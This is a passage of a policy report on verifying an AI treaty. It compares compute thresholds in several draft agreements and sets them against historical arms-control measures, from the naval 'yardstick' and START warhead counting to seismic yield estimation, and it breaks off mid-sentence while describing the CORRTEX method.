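# Comparing the capability of unlike AI systems for treaty verification

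## What would an AI treaty have to measure?

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit the AI systems that its parties may build or run, and each party would need to verify that the others comply. Verification requires a quantity that inspectors can determine, such as a number of missiles or a weight of uranium. AI systems have no such obvious unit. Two equally capable systems may differ in size, internal design, the number of chips they use and how long they compute before answering, so a limit on any one of these can constrain one developer but not another. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023. Most of the drafts limit the computation that goes into a system, on the assumption that more computation generally makes a system more capable.

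### How developers build and run a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A model consists largely of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers first run this process over an enormous body of text (pre-training), then do more targeted training, for instance on worked examples or on problems with checkable answers (post-training). Using the finished model is called inference. A user supplies a prompt, and the model computes a reply token by token.

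Training a model and running it both require arithmetic. A FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the word is also used for a total of such operations. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; the rate then corresponds to the car's speed. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power in general. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used when someone runs it.

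For a model of conventional design, engineers estimate training compute as roughly six operations per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or 10^24 FLOP, to train. Running the same model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is tiny by comparison. But a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, and according to the article, inference over the model's lifetime can use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than training.

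Developers and lawmakers disagree about what to include in a model's training compute, so two governments could honestly report different totals for the same model. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and post-training. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used for every activity meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a model as new once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

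### Hardware, computation and capability

A treaty could limit the chips a party owns, the computation it performs with them, or what the resulting systems can do. Inspectors can learn about each at a different time.

Chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, so a state can declare and register them, and let others count them, before any training starts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A limit on hardware restricts how much computing a party can do in a given time, but not what the party uses it for. The same cluster can forecast the weather, serve chatbots or train a forbidden model.

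Computation can be assessed before, during and after a training run. A developer has to plan a large run and can estimate its FLOP in advance. Inspectors with access to the chips can follow the run as it happens and check the declared total against records afterwards. This explains much of the appeal of compute limits, because a state that learns of a planned violation can still object before the model exists.

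Drafters are mainly worried about capability, but it is the last thing they can observe. Researchers can forecast some of it. Scaling laws, curves fitted to past training runs, relate training compute fairly smoothly to a model's average error in predicting text, but much less smoothly to practical skills. The law-journal article gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct answer as a failure. The article responds that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. The dispute changes little for a treaty, because a party that wants to forbid a particular skill needs to know when that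 skill will arrive under either explanation.

Testing a finished model removes the need to forecast but brings other difficulties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals of the preceding two years and found wide agreement that AI model testing was immature. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone do harm. For example, a model may score well on biology questions but be unable to help someone build a weapon.

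The same review explains why drafters did not use other measures. Parameter counts rise and fall with training compute but are harder to monitor. Nobody has an objective, standard way to measure the quality of training data. Architecture and training methods are even harder to quantify. PauseAI, a campaign group, did include a limit on expected capabilities in its proposal, set at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, but conceded that such a limit might be hard to enforce.

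### The thresholds on offer

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four concentrate on verification methods and don't set a threshold. The other four, all from 2025, are complete enough to set one: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

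| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring of training above (FLOP) | Ban on speed above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring of speed above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

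Scher and colleagues would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that raises a model's capability, regardless of how many FLOP the modification uses.

The thresholds for the bans span a factor of a thousand. Older proposals started lower. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds for regulation from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and the lowest comes from a 2023 paper that Miotti co-wrote. Domestic law has tended to start higher. The EU presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26. Domestic rules of this kind only attach duties to a model, so a legislator can set the threshold near the frontier. A treaty that bans training has to set its threshold below the compute needed to train a dangerous system,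 whatever that amount is.

A cap on speed complements a cap on total computation by limiting how soon a developer can reach that total. At the 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues allow, a training run would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach their ban at 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, so the same run would take 116 days. The two speed caps correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022 that many of these documents use as a unit.

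*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by MIRI's governance team, gives a similar calculation for the team's own draft. It estimates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would escape monitoring, would take 730 days to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen chips over 730 days supply about 1.01 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip would have to perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, which is the H100's rated peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate therefore assumes 100 per cent utilisation, whereas large training runs commonly achieve between a third and a half of the peak. At 40 per cent, the run would take five years. If the developer used coarser 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, finishing in 730 days would require 50 per cent utilisation, which is ambitious but possible. The estimate is therefore cautious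 for 16-bit training and about right for 8-bit training. The definition of the limit also has a gap, because a bare FLOP count treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring for the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin. Sixteen H100s would pass it in about a week at full speed, or in under three weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. MIRI acknowledges that a cluster of that size is probably too small to monitor reliably.

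### The case for counting computation

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but it argues that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. It gives four reasons for using compute thresholds, adapted from earlier work. Training compute roughly tracks capability. Developers can estimate it before they begin, so they are unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. Outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips. It also tracks the money and equipment a project needs, so the rule would exempt hobbyists and small laboratories.

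The team concedes three limits. Better data and algorithms can make a model with less compute stronger than one with more. Researchers understand the effect of compute in pre-training fairly well, but are far less sure of its effect in post-training or at inference. And the rules for counting FLOP are still ambiguous in places.

How much these concessions matter depends on what else the treaty forbids. MIRI claims that compute tracks capability provided that progress in algorithms slows, and its draft treaty tries to slow that progress by restricting research. Inspectors would check monitored training runs against a list of approved methods, all older than the agreement, and flag anything newer. Without such a freeze, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and any fixed compute threshold stops indicating the same capability within a few years. Proposals without a research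 ban rely on revising the threshold. Miotti and his co-author suggested in 2023 that the parties meet at least once a year to do this. Heim and Koessler, who research compute governance, thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months, which few treaty bodies could manage.

Even with the freeze, the threshold is a guess, and MIRI presents it as one. The team writes that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. It is betting that 10^24 is too few with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 is too few even with methods developed illicitly afterwards. It defends a low threshold by analogy with driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. But a threshold this low is a considerable restriction. Training at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, by the team's estimate, and the ban would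 have covered two models from 2025 that the team did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Developers could keep using such models but could not train new ones of that size.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, leaving the verdict to tests and other evidence. A rough measure is tolerable for this purpose because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary examination, although a dangerous model below the threshold still goes unnoticed. If the threshold instead determines what is banned, every error in the measure either forbids a harmless project or allows a dangerous one. Much of the disagreement over whether compute is "good enough" arises because some people have a filter in mind and others a ban.

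### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not yet taken up the question of measurement. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these steps include no verification or enforcement and classes them as confidence-building rather than arms control. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke,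 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), says the compact would rest on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Neither the Chinese account nor the British announcement names a measure of capability or a threshold, and neither do the passages Lonergan quotes from the two governments' September statements. One is most likely to appear in a set of international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

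### Requirements for a usable measure

Negotiators who did take up the question would need a measure with five properties.

- It ranks systems correctly. A more capable system should score higher than a less capable one, above all near the limit, where the score decides what a party may do.
- It covers new designs. Drafters will define the measure with existing models in mind, and developers will change their designs long before the parties can renegotiate the text.
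- A rival can check it. If only the developer can determine the value, the other parties have nothing but a declaration. The check also has to come early enough to act on, which favours quantities that inspectors can observe before or during training.
- It resists gaming. Once a limit applies, every developer gains a reason to lower the score without lowering the capability, for example by moving work from pre-training, which the treaty counts, to inference, which it may not.
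- It reveals few secrets. Training methods and data are valuable to competitors and to armed forces, and no state will open them freely to a rival. MIRI's list of approved algorithms shows how hard this is to reconcile with the other properties: it would keep FLOP counts meaningful, but inspectors could enforce it only by learning which methods a developer uses.

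## How have arms treaties counted weapons that were not alike?

Arms negotiators had to compare unlike systems long before AI. A cruiser differs from a battleship, a bomber with twenty weapons differs from a missile with one, and a tank from 1955 is much less capable than one from 1985. Since the 1920s, governments have put such weapons under common limits in naval treaties, nuclear treaties, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe and an arrangement on missile exports. Each time, they had to choose which differences to count, and they then adapted their weapons to that choice.

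### Warships

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies by weight. A ship's weight, called its displacement, changes with its load, so the parties had to define a common loading. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship crewed, armed and supplied for war, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel favoured navies that needed range. The US Navy lacked bases in the Pacific and wanted battleships that could sail more than 10,000 nautical miles without refuelling, according to *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989).

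The naval history site Naval Gazing (2018) gives the battleship allowances as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. It did not count speed, armour, crews or overseas bases.

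Even tonnage, a single well-defined quantity, caused confusion. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that in 1927 the British revealed they had measured their battleships in "legend" tons rather than standard tons. Their battle fleet totalled about 604,000 standard tons, so the ratio of the British, American and Japanese fleets was closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 that the Americans had aimed for.

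The Washington agreement's drafters meant 10,000 tons as a maximum, but navies built their new cruisers up to that limit, and it became the standard size. By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns under construction, and Japan had eight under construction or planned. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) called the type abnormal and attributed its features to the agreement's "arbitrary characteristics." Captain Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, complained in 1930 that its designers had sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns.

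A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed to limit the total number of cruisers. The Americans wanted large ships for long voyages, while the British wanted at least seventy cruisers, many of them small, to patrol trade routes around the world. Equal tonnage would not have given the two navies equal strength, since their ships differed so much. In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson therefore proposed a formula for "equivalent tonnage" that accounted for age, size and guns. Hoover (1929), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters the next day that tonnage "does not represent the fighting strength of ships". The formula soon became known as the "yardstick".

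Two versions survive. Admiral Hilary Jones, a retired officer who advised the government on naval limitation, proposed

E = D × A × G

where E is fighting value, D is displacement, A is an age factor and G is a gun factor. A starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year. G is 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, wanted to leave out the guns and use a curve for age:

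E = D × A, with A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

Here n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, which implies that K is 972.

One example is the comparison between a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns and a twelve-year-old American Omaha-class cruiser of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Washington proposed to balance the fleets as of 1936, when the Omahas would be about that old.

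| Measure | New 8-inch cruiser | Omaha class at 12 years | Omahas per new cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement alone | 10,000 | 7,500 | 1.33 |
| Jones's formula | 10,000 | 7,500 × 0.76 × 0.96 = 5,472 | 1.83 |
| General Board's formula | 10,000 | 7,500 × 0.805 = 6,034 | 1.66 |

The two formulas also account for a ship's age differently. Until a ship is about fifteen years old, the Board's curve gives the higher age factor, and after that Jones's straight line does. Many British cruisers dated from the First World War, while most of the American ones were planned but not yet built, so the shape of the curve affected how many new ships the United States could claim. Nobody could test which formula treated age correctly. The Board itself objected that the age and gun factors were subjective because they depended on the values one chose.

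The politicians hoped a rough formula would be enough. In a July 1929 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (Office of the Historian, 1929), Secretary of State Henry Stimson proposed leaving out armour and speed because they were "entirely relative" to the other factors, and did not expect "a mathematical nicety". But the two governments never worked from one agreed set of numbers. Jones and the Board withheld the values in their formulas from the British. Dawes, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, passed on a suggestion that a "naval mathematician" from each side meet confidentially to compare the two sets of figures. Washington preferred to agree first on which factors to include.

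At a White House meeting on 11 September 1929, President Hoover had the Board's secretary apply the yardstick to a proposed British fleet of fifty cruisers. The result was an American fleet of twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new 6-inch cruisers. Adding the gun factor reduced the five new cruisers to four and a half. Hoover thought the admirals had accepted these figures as parity, but they replied that afternoon that they had only confirmed the arithmetic, as Price describes.

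By then the dispute had narrowed to three ships. According to a later telegram in the Office of the Historian collection, the British wanted three of the twenty-one American heavy cruisers to carry 6-inch guns, and the Americans refused. Under Jones's gun factor the difference was worth 3 × 10,000 × 0.04, or 1,200 tons, against a British cruiser fleet of 339,000 tons. Yet the dispute lasted until the London conference of 1930. The formula evidently left out much of what the two sides cared about. The Board wanted the heavier gun for ships operating alone, and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, feared that more American heavy cruisers would entitle Japan to more.

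At London, Stimson spoke of the yardstick's "futility", and the delegates went back to categories. They classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light, and set each navy a tonnage limit for each class. The United States was allowed 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 tons of light ones, and Britain 146,800 and 192,200. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, keeps the Washington rules for displacement. Categories let each navy have more of the ships it wanted without requiring the delegates to agree on a general measure of a cruiser's worth.

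One exchange rate did get into the treaty. Under Article 18, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers that it gave up. Jones's gun factor would have allowed only about 10,400 tons. But giving up all three at the treaty rate would have brought the American total to 339,000 tons, the same as the British total. The rate therefore appears to come from the totals the politicians wanted rather than from an estimate of fighting value.

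The new line between heavy and light cruisers led to new designs. Japan armed each ship of its Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, so that they counted as light cruisers, and later replaced these with 8-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing, the class also violated the tonnage limit. Other navies could count the ships and had a fair idea of their guns, but they could not weigh the ships, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them.

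### Nuclear missiles and bombers

The United States and the Soviet Union began by counting what they could observe by satellite. Their 1972 interim agreement, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. The United States could keep 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 silos and up to 950 tubes. The agreement did not limit bombers, in which the United States led, or the number of warheads on each missile.

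Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. By 1975 the United States had deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. They counted as 550 launchers under the agreement but carried 1,650 warheads. The freeze on launchers thus gave each side a reason to put more warheads on each missile.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, therefore limited warheads too. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers with up to 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the American MX, and multiplied it by the number deployed, so inspectors did not have to count every warhead. They could inspect a missile to check that it carried no more than its assigned number.

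Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry as many as twenty. A hundred B-52s with these missiles added 1,000 warheads to the count but could carry 2,000. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

START I also limited the total throw-weight of each side's ballistic missiles to 3,600 tonnes. Throw-weight is the weight that a missile can send towards its targets, including warheads and the equipment that releases them. It mattered to the Americans because a large Soviet missile could later be fitted with more or heavier warheads than it carried at the time. Because throw-weight is a measure of performance, the parties could not determine it by looking at a silo. They based it largely on flight tests, and agreed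 to exchange the data that missiles transmit in flight and not to encrypt it.

New START, signed in 2010, dropped the throw-weight limit. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* lists a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The parties counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors could check by sampling. Every bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The Hindu describes a photograph of a B-52 with the twenty weapons it can carry: fourteen cruise missiles and six bombs.

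New START's count of one warhead per bomber reflected both the limits of inspection and a judgement about how dangerous bombers are. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites the explanation that bomber weapons normally sit in storage, so an inspector would find nothing to count on the aircraft and the negotiators had to pick a number. According to the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), the United States was willing to count actual loads, but Russia objected to the openness this required. These accounts explain why the negotiators used a fixed number but not why they chose one, since a flat ten per bomber would have needed no openness either. The official American reason for a low count was that bombers are slow and their crews can be recalled, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START*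 reports this reason and disputes it.

The treaty total could be too high or too low, depending on whether it was used to measure the weapons ready to launch or the weapons that could be loaded. In September 2015 the United States had 1,538 deployed warheads under the treaty, but only around 1,450 on its missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time*. The remaining 90 or so were bombers, each counted as one warhead, which normally carried no nuclear weapons. The total therefore slightly overstated the number of weapons ready to launch. But it was far below the number that could be loaded. A B-2 could carry sixteen weapons and a B-52 twenty, so 90 full bombers could carry between 1,440 and 1,800, for a total of roughly 2,900 to 3,250 with the missile warheads.

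The rule also left each side more of its allowance for missiles. Sixty bombers counted at ten warheads each would have used 600 of the 1,550 warheads allowed. Counted at one each, they used 60, which left 540 more for missiles. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out when the treaty was new that counting bombers this way made room for more warheads on fast ballistic missiles, which the official reasoning treated as more dangerous than bombers.

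### Armies in Europe

During the 1970s the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency developed a way to compare ground forces with one number. Analysts gave each weapon an effectiveness index (WEI) relative to a reference weapon of the same kind, based on qualities such as firepower, mobility and protection. They then multiplied it by a weight for the whole category, since a tank contributes more than a mortar, and added up the results to get a weighted unit value (WUV):

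unit score = sum of (category weight × weapon index × number of weapons)

Analysts divided a force's score by the score of a standard American armoured division to give its size in "armored division equivalents". They could then compare the two alliances' forces even though their divisions differed in size and equipment.

Critics objected that the category weights came from military officers' judgement and that the result could depend on those weights. Suppose force A has 300 tanks and 100 artillery pieces, and force B has 200 tanks and 250 artillery pieces, all of average quality. With a weight of 100 for a tank and 50 for an artillery piece, A scores 35,000 and B scores 32,500. If the artillery weight rises to 80, B leads by 40,000 to 38,000, although neither force has changed.

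Adding up scores also assumes that a tank is worth the same with or without infantry to protect it, and in a forest or on a plain. The method left out training, supply and command. Patrick Allen of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later developed "situational" scores, which changed with the terrain, the type of battle and the mix of weapons. These scores were better for simulating wars but of little use for a treaty, because a tank would no longer have had a fixed score.

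The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, used no such scores. It gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact the same ceilings in five categories:

- 20,000 battle tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

Physical features determined each weapon's category. A battle tank, for instance, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes empty and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres. An inspector could settle most cases with a list and a tape measure. An old Soviet T-55 counted the same as a modern German Leopard 2.

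NATO members passed newer tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which destroyed older ones, so the alliance reduced its numbers and raised its average quality. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural mountains, outside the treaty area. It also transferred three army divisions to its navy and argued that they no longer counted. The other parties protested, which led to a settlement in 1991. The states still destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors could verify this. NATO had worried mainly about the large Soviet lead in tanks and artillery, and a count that ignored quality was enough to remove that lead.

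### Missile exports

Seven governments began the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries, in 1987. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. That payload is roughly the weight of a simple early nuclear warhead. Members are supposed to refuse most requests for such systems.

A missile does not have one fixed range, because it flies further with a lighter load. In the simplest case, without air resistance or losses during the climb, two equations describe the trade-off:

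final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / mass after the fuel is gone)

range = (final speed)² / 9.81

A missile might have an empty mass of 1,000 kilograms, 1,900 kilograms of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With an 800-kilogram warhead, its mass falls from 3,700 to 1,800 kilograms as the propellant burns. It reaches 1,657 metres per second and flies 280 kilometres, just under the limit. With a 500-kilogram warhead, the mass falls from 3,400 to 1,500 kilograms, and the same missile flies about 360 kilometres.

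China advertised its M-11 missile as able to carry 800 kilograms to 280 kilometres, and argued that the limits did not cover it. The United States disagreed and imposed sanctions in 1993 over transfers to Pakistan. In a joint statement of October 1994, the two governments accepted a standard of "inherent capability", meaning that the limits apply to any missile that could deliver 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres, even if it has never been advertised or tested with that range and payload. START I, by contrast, relied mainly on a missile's performance in tests. A rule based on potential covers missiles whose full capability has not been disclosed or tested, but someone has to calculate that potential, and the designer knows the missile best.

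Exporters have designed to this limit as well. Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a missile for its own army, has a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The two parameters also cover systems that few people had in mind in 1987, such as large surveillance drones, which can exceed both and so fall into the same class as ballistic missiles. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour more leniently, which in effect added speed as a third parameter for its own exports.

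### Why crude categories usually won

Negotiators mostly settled on rough categories, though the naval powers first tried seriously to agree on a weighted formula. No other negotiators did, and only analysts used the army scores. The final treaties still included weights, such as ten warheads for a cruise-missile bomber, one for any bomber under New START, and 15,166 tons for a heavy cruiser. The parties accepted these weights because they were fixed numbers, written into the text and attached to identifiable objects. Anyone could work out the consequences before signing, and no later dispute about performance could change the numbers.

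Throw-weight is the best counterexample among the treaties between rivals, since it put the performance of quite different missiles on one scale. Unlike Jones's gun factor, though, it had a physical unit, and the other side could check it from flight data. Rivals also accepted conversions where a measured signal could stand in for the forbidden quantity, such as estimates of a nuclear test's size from seismic waves or of a centrifuge's output.

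Governments did use complicated formulas for decades to rate computers for export controls. An exporting government applies such a formula to its own companies' sales, so it doesn't have to persuade a rival that the weights are fair. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would have to persuade each other. A plain limit in FLOP needs no such weights, but developers could design around it, as navies did with the tonnage limit.

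## How have inspectors converted a measurable signal into the quantity a treaty limits?

Two agreements between adversaries relied on using quantities inspectors could measure to estimate ones they could not. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the energy of underground nuclear explosions, which outsiders had to estimate from ground shaking thousands of kilometres away. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to keep the country about a year from having enough uranium for a bomb, but inspectors could only count centrifuges and weigh uranium. An AI treaty would need a similar conversion if it limited capability but inspectors could measure only computation.

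### From ground motion to kilotons

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the test ban treaty in about three weeks. According to a participant's recollections, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), they had it printed with a blank space for the limit, which Nixon and Brezhnev settled in Moscow. They chose 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A kiloton is 10^12 calories, roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

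American seismologists had no instruments at the Soviet test site, so they used stations more than 2,000 kilometres away. These recorded P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and arrive first. The magnitude of an explosion is

m = log10(A / T) + B

where A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the duration of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Seismologists average m over many stations, because a single one can be far off. They then use explosions of known energy, or yield, to fit a straight line:

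m = a + b log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. To estimate an unknown yield, inspectors solve the equation for Y: Y = 10^((m − a) / b).

The values of a and b depend on the test site, which made the conversion difficult. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well, so an explosion there has a larger magnitude than one of equal yield in Nevada. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives one pair of equations for the two sites, and the National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives another. The table uses each pair to convert a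 magnitude of 6.08.

| Source of the constants | Test site | Equation | Yield at magnitude 6.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalturin and colleagues | Semipalatinsk | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y) | 149 kilotons |
| Khalturin and colleagues | Nevada | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y) | 464 kilotons |
| National Academies | Semipalatinsk | m = 4.45 + 0.77 log10(Y) | 131 kilotons |
| National Academies | Nevada | m = 3.87 + 0.86 log10(Y) | 371 kilotons |

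An analyst who used the Nevada constants for a Soviet test just under the limit would conclude that its yield was about three times the limit.

The American government knew about the problem and subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes, but experts disagreed about its size. Small differences mattered because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. With b at 0.75, changing the correction by 0.1 changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or 1.36, enough to raise an estimate of 150 kilotons to 204.

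Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting the Soviet site. Some waves travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock below Nevada. For explosions that produced equal surface waves, the P-wave magnitudes of the two sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. Panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

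### The accusations of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the seismic evidence and disagreed. With a low bias correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests when the same method was used. Because measurements scatter, about half of the estimates will be above the limit if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons.

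The administration's supporters also pointed out that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had grown about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit at first, the later tests must have exceeded it. Other seismologists replied that the same pattern had occurred in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

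Random scatter gives a cheater little protection. The State Department put the uncertainty of its method at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, calculated that a 300-kiloton test would have one chance in 40 of appearing to comply, and that the chance of two such tests both appearing to comply would be one in 1,600. The second figure holds only if the errors are independent. A wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so recording more tests does not reveal it. To check the correction, seismologists needed at least one Soviet explosion whose yield they knew.

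For a long time, the best public candidate for calibrating seismic magnitude against yield was a blast that the Soviet Union used in January 1965 to dig a reservoir. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, inferred its yield from the crater. According to Soviet engineers, the crater's radius was 51 metres multiplied by Y^(1/3.4), where Y is the yield in kilotons. The radius was 204 metres, so the yield was 4^3.4, or about 111 kilotons. They also added 0.13 to the magnitude, because an explosion that breaks through the surface produces a weaker signal than one that stays underground.

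### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on the spot with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the nearest point outwards and short-circuits it. Equipment on the surface records how the length of intact cable shrinks, and analysts calculate how fast the shock wave is expanding. They then find the yield that best fits the formula

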